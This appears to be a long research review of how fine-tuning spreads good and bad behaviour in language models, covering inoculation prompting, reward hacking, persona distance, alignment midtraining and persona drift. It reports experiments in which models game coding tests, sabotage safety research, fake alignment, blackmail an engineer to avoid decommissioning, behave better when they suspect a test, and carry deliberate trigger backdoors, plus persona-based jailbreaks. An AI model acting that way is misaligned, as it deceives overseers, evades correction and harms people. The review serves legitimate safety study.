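In inoculation, the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour and also always differs from the prompt used in the test. Riché and nielsrolf (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that many studies don't separate the effects of these two features. A model may tie everything it learns to any fixed text in the training prompts, and then show less of what it learned once that text is gone.

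The researchers checked this by repeating seven earlier set-ups with irrelevant training prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In most set-ups, at least one irrelevant prompt suppressed some of what the model had learned, and occasionally one worked as well as an inoculation prompt. When the researchers trained Qwen models with their default system prompt and tested them with "You are a helpful assistant", misalignment was already lower than when the two prompts matched. Rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, so that no fixed text remained, usually restored the traits the researchers wanted to keep, but often restored the bad ones too.

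The pattern didn't hold in the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, where irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more, and one of the seven set-ups was inconclusive. Most of the results come from single training runs. Riché and nielsrolf don't claim that earlier findings are wrong about the direction of the effect, and they think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly does what its inventors say. But part of its measured effect comes from the change of prompt, and they can't say how much.

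The same difficulty affects research on emergent misalignment more generally. A low rate of misaligned answers may mean that the model didn't learn the bad behaviour, or that it learned to show it only under the training prompt. Domingues and colleagues compare harmful training with training on good answers to the same prompts, which rules out effects of the prompts. This control can't distinguish the two explanations, because a model trained on good answers would score near zero either way. Riché and nielsrolf suggest adding irrelevant prompts as a baseline, or using separate system prompts for the baseline, the intervention and the test.

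### Reward hacking in realistic training

Most of these experiments use small, artificial datasets. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which came closer to ordinary model development. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by ending a program before any of its tests run.

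*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model about some possible hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic document fine-tuning (training on generated articles in the style of pretraining text). They then trained it with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where those hacks earned reward. Once the model had learned to hack, in unrelated tests it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

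MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied RLHF with chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task instead of holding a conversation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that RLHF with more diverse prompts worked. This fits Mai and Kaczér's account, since a repair needs good answers in the contexts where the bad behaviour occurs.

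Inoculating the model with a training prompt that described hacking as acceptable also reduced the wider misalignment, by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. But the tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the model would behave if a similar prompt appeared in use. When the researchers instead added such a prompt to finished transcripts and trained on them with supervised fine-tuning, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tests.

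Attempts to reproduce the main result have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, consistently produced reward hacking in open models but only sometimes produced broad misalignment. One of their Olmo models framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. In the RL-only experiments, where nobody had told the models about the hacks, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned to cheat but scored about zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests. Both models do become broadly misaligned after SFT on bad examples. The researchers' best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the two models specific tricks without changing their character.

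In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced in Llama-3.3-70B both the spread of misalignment from reward hacking and the use of a prompt instruction during training to counter it. They also tried to inoculate the model by first training it on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended that opinion when challenged. After it learned to hack, though, it scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than it did without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Jose and Stastny think the documents failed to override an existing association between hacking and misconduct. Work on conditional behaviour suggests another reason, which is that a belief stays with the model in every context, whereas a developer can remove an instruction from the prompt after training.

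### The persona hierarchy model

Zhao and colleagues propose that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when nobody instructs it otherwise, and that this persona influences the model under every other prompt. If they are right, training that changes the default persona should affect behaviour under many prompts, while training under a prompt that calls up a very different persona should mostly affect that persona.

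In a small experiment that motivated the idea, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. The behaviour carried over even when a system prompt instructed the model to refuse such requests. It still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none.

The main test was the one that taught small models to mention goblins. With the other three behaviours, which were flattering users, reasoning briefly and reward hacking, it covered 120 fine-tuned models. Zhao and colleagues define the narrowness of a behaviour as

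narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A behaviour that appears in 60% of answers under its own prompt and 10% under the others has a narrowness of 50 points. To measure how far a prompt is from the default, the researchers averaged the model's internal states over 10,000 web texts, once with the prompt in front of each text and once with no system prompt. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages.

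Behaviours trained under more distant prompts spread less beyond their training context. The correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. Squaring these values suggests that distance accounts for about half of the variation in Qwen3-4B and a third in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance to rank prompts, not to estimate how far a particular behaviour will spread.

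They also looked for the part of the network's internal state that the behaviour depends on. They used activation patching, which replaces part of the trained model's internal state with the corresponding part from the untrained model to see whether the behaviour weakens. Replacing the state at the system prompt had the larger effect for narrow behaviours, while for broad ones the larger effect came from replacing the state at the markers that open the assistant's turn, which every conversation shares. This agrees well with the Piggyback Hypothesis about those markers.

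Bringing a prompted persona closer to the model's unprompted one made trained behaviour spread more widely. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model under a playful-mentor prompt to write as it would with no prompt, using web text unrelated to the later task. They then taught it reward hacking under the same prompt. The narrowness of the hacking fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, which means it was as common elsewhere as under its own prompt. For flattery, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6. But a control that brought two unrelated personas together, and barely changed the distance between the prompted and unprompted personas, also reduced the narrowness of flattery, to 16.9, so some of the drop for flattery must have come from the extra training itself.

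These measurements may not justify the word "persona". The distance compares average internal states, and one of the 15 prompts was a string of gibberish, which doesn't describe a character. A prompt far from the default may simply be unusual, and the predictions would be the same under that interpretation.

### Keeping a behaviour where it was trained

If changes to the default persona cause the spread, protecting that persona should prevent it. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective:

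loss = task loss under the training prompt + w × KL(new model, original model) under the default prompt

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how much the model changes under the default prompt but not under the training prompt, where the usual KL penalty in RLHF applies.

The new penalty was tested on Qwen3-4B with coding problems that contained a loophole. The model could get full marks for a wrong solution by writing its own version of the test function. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it exploited the loophole in 42–55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, and a prompt that forbade hacking didn't help. With the new penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt tested. The model trained with this penalty solved 44.2% of the problems under the training prompt, compared with 38.0% before training and 45.4% after ordinary training. The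 usual KL penalty also stopped the hacking, but the model solved only 40.7% of the problems. Inoculation was unreliable, with hacking rates from 23.3% to 45.1% and large differences between runs.

When Zhao and colleagues used SFT to teach Llama to hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut hacking under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5% of answers, but barely changed it under the training prompt (87.9% to 86.7%). They suggest that the two methods differ because SFT shows the model the hack in every example, while reinforcement learning can reward only the hacks the model tries. A penalty that makes hacks rarer gives reinforcement learning fewer of them to reward.

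This result also helps explain the mixtures of insecure code and chat. One version of the penalty, which trains the model on its own original answers alongside the new task, had nearly the same effect on Llama. Dubiński and colleagues did much the same thing when they mixed insecure code with chat answers from GPT-4.1. In both cases the benign data preserved the default behaviour, while the bad behaviour survived in its own context. Zhao and colleagues also use their penalty to make deliberate backdoors more precise. In a model trained on risky financial advice triggered by a secret code, the penalty reduced misalignment without the code from 49.3% to 4.6% and left it at about 61% with the code. That would suit a developer who wants a behaviour in only one setting, but a developer trying to remove the behaviour would be left with a conditionally misaligned model that passes the standard tests.

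On this account, the patching view and the persona view describe two ends of one scale. Training with no system prompt, or with a bland one, changes something that other contexts share, so training on insecure code can affect a model's advice about marriage. Training under a prompt far from the default mostly changes the response to that prompt and to others that put the network in a similar state. Preference training for a general assistant usually happens near the default, which would explain why it affects tone and professed opinions in so many contexts. Training that fixes a behaviour only in chat can still leave it in agentic work if the network represents the two very differently.

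Zhao and colleagues tested only contexts set by fixed system prompts, so that last step goes beyond their results. In the fish recipes the context was the subject of the user's question, and in agentic work it can build up over many turns. Nobody has yet shown that distance from the default persona predicts how far a behaviour spreads in those cases.

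## Can good behaviour be made to spread as widely as bad?

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved well in conversation but did alarming things in some tests where they acted on their own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. Its experiments compared training on near copies of the tests with training on quite different material, so they are the most direct evidence on whether a developer can make good behaviour spread.

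The tests are fictional dilemmas. In the best known, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. Other dilemmas let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call these tests honeypots because each contains bait. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1, so the cause was not specific to one company.

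Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's alignment training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat without tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar setting falls back on what it learned in pretraining, where stories about an AI facing shutdown often end badly. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct was tied to the Claude character.

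### Correct actions and the reasons for them

The obvious fix is to train the model on situations like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas modelled on the honeypots, sampled answers, and kept about 10,000 in which the model did not take the misaligned action. After supervised fine-tuning on these answers, Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

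The researchers then kept the same kind of dilemma but changed the answers. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception as it wrote the new answers, then deleted the prompt before training. These answers also avoided the bait, but more of them discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%. "Reasons" here means the explanation in the answer itself. Hidden reasoning was switched off for all of these datasets.

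A simple patching view does not predict the first result, since training on near copies of the test should have been enough to fix the model's behaviour on it. One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that a good action is weak evidence about character. In the earlier example, one flawed program raised the probability of a malicious Assistant from 1% to 63%. One sound program would lower it from 1% to only about 0.5%, because even the malicious character writes sound code half the time. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong gives much stronger evidence about character.

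Another possible explanation is that the model was less likely to give the second set of answers on its own, so training on them changed it more. The first set consisted of answers it was already likely to give. If it avoided the bait 78% of the time, the push towards avoiding it was only about 0.22 at the point of decision. The second set came from a model with extra instructions, and those answers became less probable once the instructions were removed. Kutasov and colleagues also mention that training on highly aligned answers reduces misalignment more when a prompt asking for ruthlessness precedes them. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, and it fits the idea that training on surprising answers has a larger effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need answers that are just as unlike the model's own but contain no ethical reasoning.

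### Giving advice about someone else's dilemma

The training dilemmas closely resembled the honeypot tests, so even a large drop in bad behaviour on those tests might have been a patch. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude explains the trade-offs but declines to name a threshold, because that decision belongs to the people who know the grid and are responsible for it.

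| Training data added | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct actions with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the results of training on the test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on a broader automated audit, where training on the dilemmas had brought little improvement.

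The advice's effect depended on the quality of its answers, not on how much it differed from the test. Claude wrote each answer, then rewrote it to better fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the model trained on the advice took misaligned actions 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Rewriting can change an answer's tone, length and thoroughness as well as its reasons, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

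Anthropic's released models show the same difference. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on the test-like dilemmas, and in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. The blackmail scores therefore didn't show how widely each model's good behaviour had spread. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem.

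The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that "out of distribution" is too coarse a term for such comparisons. If a network has learned to recognise three- and five-tined forks, a four-tined fork is new but lies between familiar cases, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below is new in several ways. The advice data differs from the honeypots in who faces the dilemma and whether there is an opportunity to act. In both, however, someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. If the network represents that shared feature strongly, the linear model of fine-tuning predicts a large effect despite the different setting.

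The essay also recommends varying features that should make no difference. Kutasov and colleagues did this in reinforcement learning on chat tasks containing harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but added more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that the model never needed. Scores on the honeypots then improved a little faster. Including tool definitions in the prompt, even for unused tools, seems to have made the safety training carry over better to settings where the model uses tools.

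### Reasoning over written rules

OpenAI took a different route in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers give a prompt and the relevant safety policy to a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. The model writes out its reasoning, citing the policy, and then an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, scores each result several times. The researchers keep only the results whose lowest score is good, in case one reading missed a problem.

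The model then trains on these results by supervised fine-tuning, with the policy deleted from the prompt so that it has to learn to recall the rules. Next, the second model supplies a reward for reinforcement learning, this time based only on the answers, to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

Against the strongest StrongREJECT attacks, o1 scored 0.88 for safety, compared with 0.37 for GPT-4o. (Millière cites a lower figure for o1.) On XSTest, o1 also answered slightly more of the harmless questions, 93% compared with 88%. The two models differ in many ways besides this training, so the experiments on a variant of o1-mini are more informative about the method. In those experiments, using safety data only in supervised fine-tuning, or only in reinforcement learning, gave results between those of no safety training and those of the full method.

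This comes closer to the deliberation Millière asks for than Anthropic's advice data does, because the model works through the rules before each answer. But the rules in the 2024 version mainly cover what a user may ask for, and they give little guidance on what an agent should do when it could get away with hiding something from its employer.

In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tried the method on that problem. They measured "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters for the task (Digital Watch, *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*). Training reduced deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*.

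However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made them behave better. In an extreme case, a model might misbehave 13% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If training only taught it to recognise 97% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall to 0.4%, but it would act the same as before when it believed nobody was testing it. The real models may not be like this, but the drop in the measured rate alone can't rule it out.

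### Documents and stories

If the misbehaviour comes from pretraining, another remedy is to add better text of the same kind. Kutasov and colleagues did this with synthetic document fine-tuning, training a base model on invented blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, and then on a small amount of general chat. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. Training on a large set of documents that emphasised stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

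Stories can describe what a character thinks and feels as well as what it does. Kutasov and colleagues wrote roughly 12,000 stories showing good mental health, such as an AI setting boundaries or handling self-criticism calmly. Adding these to the other documents cut blackmail and other honeypot failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure the psychology mattered, and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

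Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same information written as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas training on chats in which the assistant confidently states unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. But models trained on the documents answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Opus 4.5 still shows this gap, so some of what a model learns about Claude remains knowledge about a character it does not fully play.

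To see whether the improvement would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model and trained them all with reinforcement learning. One had only general fine-tuning beforehand. The other three had also trained on the constitutional documents, two of them with additional high-quality chat data. The versions that began better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning used tasks that reward harmlessness, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that documents would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks where hacking is rewarded.

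### The same cheeses, different values

Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, each on a different set of documents about how an assistant should behave. Both sets described the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one explained them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese.

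The first model then preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The chats fit both values, so the earlier documents determined which one each model learned, though the documents had less effect alone than combined with the chats.

The linear model shows how this could work. Suppose the documents make the network represent cream cheese as strongly affordable (2) and weakly American (0.5), and that cream cheese also has a feature of its own with strength 1. Training the network to prefer cream cheese then raises its preference for an unrelated item with an affordability of 1 by 38% as much as its preference for cream cheese. For an item with an Americanness of 1, the figure is about 10%. With the other set of documents, the two percentages swap.

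Li, Wichers and colleagues then used the method against misaligned actions in agentic tests like Anthropic's. Their documents discussed why fear of being replaced can distort judgment and why good ends do not justify every means, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The later chats were simple, with one question and one answer each. With both stages, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning in the style of deliberative alignment, without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. That comparison included only the supervised stage, so it doesn't show how well full deliberative alignment would have worked.

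The documents' advantage also depends on how much chat data a developer has. Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as much chat data to do equally well. But with up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did as well without the documents as with them, and misalignment fell close to zero either way.

It is less clear from the experiments whether reasons work better than rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote three documents with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one divided them into many detailed subrules. Both the explanations and the subrules improved behaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the explanations reduced the rate of this failure from 20% to 2%, while the subrules reduced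 it to 12%.

### When documents and examples disagree

In real training, examples often conflict with what a developer has written down. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Its documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, or dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The later examples were ambiguous because the crew favoured by the charter was always also the cheapest.

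The documents then determined which motive a GLM-4.5-Air model adopted. In tests where the two motives conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew reduced this to 13%, even though the model had already been trained on 190 million tokens of documents. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

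Baines and colleagues find it surprising that so few examples could do this, but the linear model predicts it. It treats a language model's score for a crew as the sum of a charter weight, if the charter favours that crew, and a price weight, if the price does. If the documents leave these weights at 0.8 and 0.2, every ambiguous example already gets its target score of 1. When the charter and the price favour different crews and the price should win, training lowers the charter weight and raises the price weight until they are 0 and 1. The ambiguous examples don't prevent this change, because 0 + 1 gives the same score as 0.8 + 0.2. They fit any two weights that sum to 1, so the documents determined which pair the model learned until a few conflicting examples did so instead.

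A model also has to apply principles that none of its examples demonstrate. Of the charter's seven clauses, five appeared in the examples and two only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% of the time with them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without giving examples of dispatchers applying them. In a second setting, which used a made-up version of Python, models became less likely to use the undemonstrated rules as fine-tuning went on.

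OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports an even weaker effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly. They then trained both on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the two models differed as expected. On most chat tests they did about equally well, and usually at least as well as a model trained without the documents. On tests of agents, none of the three was clearly better on average.

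These results contradict Anthropic's less than they seem to. OpenAI used stories about AIs making particular choices, while Anthropic also used long discussions of a constitution and why Claude should follow it. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning rewarded good conduct, while OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions. Such documents may help a model generalise from later training that encourages the same behaviour, but their effect may not last through training that encourages other behaviour or none in particular. Baines and colleagues warn that most of their results come from single training runs in one simple setting, and that AI companies probably have better methods than the published ones.

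### Do good and bad traits spread equally?

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran the experiment closest to emergent misalignment in reverse. They wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible steps. In one, a user who plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine asks only for calming films, and a good answer also warns that stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

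In their clearest experiment, these conversations were all about health and made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computation but had ordinary data in place of the conversations. The model trained on health did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. Given coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, it avoided cheating 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the other model. On a general misalignment test like that of Betley and colleagues, its score rose from 84.0% to 87.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

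A control shows that the reward mattered. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded general helpfulness in conversations from many fields, none of ten selected tests improved significantly. Rewarding the good traits in the same conversations improved seven. Extra caution explains only part of this. The model trained on the traits refused more often (23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2%), but it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

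Training on the traits in all fields raised scores by an average of 9.1 points across 53 tests. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used real conversations from OpenAI's products, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test, which could explain some of the gain, or the real conversations may have left less room for improvement.

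So good behaviour can spread from one field to others, but this doesn't show that it spreads as easily as bad behaviour. Six thousand examples of insecure code were enough to change GPT-4o's answers about marriage. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a different model and training method, with a carefully designed reward, so we can't compare the amounts of training directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on extra text about well-behaved AIs still became broadly misaligned after later training on bad advice, but it tested whether good behaviour survives later harmful training, not how widely it spreads.

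The starting point also distorts the comparison, because a model that rarely misbehaves has little room to improve. The probit line that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted to unsafe advice suggests a fairer measure. On the steeper line in the earlier example, bad training that raises the rate of unsafe answers in the trained field from 50% to 90% also raises the rate in another field by 31 percentage points. Good training that lowers the rate in the trained field from 50% to 10% lowers it in the other field by only 21 points, although both changes follow the same line.

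Mukherjee and colleagues trained their models only towards bad behaviour. To test whether good behaviour follows the same line, researchers could start with a model that misbehaves about half the time, then train some copies on good answers and others on bad answers to the same questions. They would use the same training method throughout and vary the amount of training. If good and bad behaviour spread equally, the points from both kinds of training should fall on one line. A flatter line for good behaviour would mean that it spreads less beyond the training questions.

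Even that experiment would treat good behaviour as only the absence of one fault. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found that a model's rank on one alignment test was only weakly related to its rank on another (the average correlation was 0.107). The tests seem to share some common factor, because a single dimension explained 28% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. But most of the variation lies outside that dimension, so a developer who makes a model more truthful can't assume that it will also be fairer or more willing to accept correction.

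## Does a persona that spreads widely also hold under pressure?

After OpenAI trained a model on good answers about health, the model also behaved better in tests on other subjects. To conclude that alignment training will keep a model behaving well in strange or hostile conditions, we would need separate evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's character, that alignment training gives it a good one, and that a good character holds up in those conditions.

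Many experiments support the claim that fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly, though most of them made models worse. There is less evidence that alignment training improves behaviour broadly, and conditional misalignment shows that good scores on the standard tests don't prove that it does. Neither claim implies that broad good behaviour will survive pressure.

The best evidence that a persona spreads widely is also evidence against its holding under pressure. GPT-4o had already been through alignment training when a few thousand examples of insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated subjects, and far fewer examples of secure code reversed the change. A good persona can therefore affect many subjects and still be overturned by a little training.

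A persona that spreads widely can even make a failure worse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that good behaviour in each of ten fields depends on a separate habit, and each habit has an independent 10% chance of failing after some later training. On average one field fails, and the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If all ten fields depend on a single persona with the same 10% chance of failing, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten fail together rises to 10%.

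### Drifting out of character

A model can leave its usual character during a long conversation, without further training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role it played convincingly. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the model's average when answering as itself. This gave a direction, the Assistant Axis. The position of the activations along it indicates how much the model is acting as its usual Assistant.

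This direction closely matches the main way the roles differ. One end has evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the other has bards, ghosts and tricksters. The main directions were nearly the same in the pretrained version of Gemma. When Lu and colleagues pushed two pretrained models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as something like a therapist or a consultant. This fits the persona account.

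Lu and colleagues looked for drift by having other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each kind of subject. The three models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness, although nobody was trying to make them misbehave. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality."

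Leaving the Assistant persona isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues had models play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question, using 2,750 openings and 440 questions. The further a model was from the Assistant in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance from the Assistant accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models that stayed near the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. The role also matters, since a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

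A model's position depended more on the latest user message than on where the model had been before, although "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved. After one user had talked Qwen into playing a criminal, a run of ordinary how-to questions returned it to the Assistant's usual range. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful requests every time, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns. The persona has some pull, though Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to it only loosely.

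They also tried holding the models in place with what they call activation capping. If h is the model's activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed, the operation is

h → h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, activations at position 2 move up to 5, and activations at position 7 stay unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ near the Assistant's typical position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on attacks that ask a model to take on another persona, and it did not lower the models' overall scores on four tests of ability.

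Those attacks had succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, while the same questions asked without the attack got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. A 60% cut from even the lowest of those success rates leaves about 26% of attacks succeeding. The method also has to be applied from outside each time the model runs, so its success doesn't show that training can produce a steady persona. Lu and colleagues caution that their users were simulated and that none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model.

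### What later training undoes

Two models can refuse harmful requests equally well and still differ greatly in how well those refusals survive further training. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects where a model may say what a drug does but must refuse to name a drug that causes a given harm. They trained several small models from scratch, with 135 million parameters each, and varied only how they handled dangerous material. After supervised fine-tuning, all the models refused direct harmful requests.

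The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a harmless task and tried to get forbidden answers out of them. Attacks succeeded 43.2% of the time on the model pretrained without the forbidden answers, and 62.0% of the time on the one pretrained on data in which those answers had been rewritten as warnings. The rate was 2.2% for a model that had seen short safety judgments throughout its pretraining text and its fine-tuning data. Removing every mention of a harmful effect also brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

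These are toy models, so the percentages won't carry over to ChatGPT or Claude. But Li, Tang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions weakened the safety of full-sized models too. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can't assume that training on harmless data preserves the model's good behaviour.

Ji and colleagues attribute such losses to elasticity, their term for the tendency of an aligned model to return towards its pretrained behaviour under further fine-tuning. They treat training as data compression, in which a model learns to encode the text it has seen more briefly. In their analysis, further training disturbs what the model learned in alignment far more than what it learned in pretraining, because pretraining uses vastly more text.

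Elasticity describes where a model ends up, but not how fast it moves at each step. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive the speed for supervised fine-tuning. Let a be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest version, which treats all prompts as alike and looks at a single word of the answer, one small training step changes a in proportion to

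a(1 − a) × (rebound + drive)

The drive measures how much more the new training answers resemble the model's aligned answers than its misaligned ones. The rebound depends on the model's own habits:

rebound = −a × Σ pᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σ qⱼ²

Here pᵢ is the share of aligned answers that begin with word i, and qⱼ is the share of misaligned answers that begin with word j. Each sum is 1 if all the answers begin with the same word, and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten first words.

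Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, always with the same stock opening, while its misaligned answers are spread evenly over ten openings. The rebound is then −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89. If the aligned answers were also spread evenly over ten openings, it would be only −0.08. If the new training data resembles neither kind of answer, the drive is zero, but the model still becomes less aligned in both cases, and much faster with the stock opening. In a real network, the size of the effect also depends on how much the new prompts overlap with the old ones.

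The factor a(1 − a) makes early measurements misleading. In the example with the stock opening, a model that is 99% aligned loses alignment about eleven times more slowly than one that has dropped to 50%. A developer who checks after a short round of fine-tuning might see almost no change and wrongly conclude that the good behaviour is stable.

The rebound changes sign when a model is mostly misaligned, so the theory predicts that bad behaviour is also easy to reverse, which fits OpenAI's quick repair of its insecure-code model. Huang and colleagues also predict that a second round of alignment works faster than the first, because the first leaves a trace even after the visible behaviour has faded. They confirmed this in experiments on safety training, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of a model's answers. Later training can evidently hide good behaviour without erasing it, just as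 it can hide old skills. This is useful to a developer who controls the final round of training, but it helps much less if others can fine-tune the model after its release.

The derivation assumes that the way prompts influence one another stays roughly constant during training. Huang and colleagues have support for this from short supervised fine-tuning runs on pretrained models, but that support does not cover the long reinforcement learning runs used to train current commercial models.

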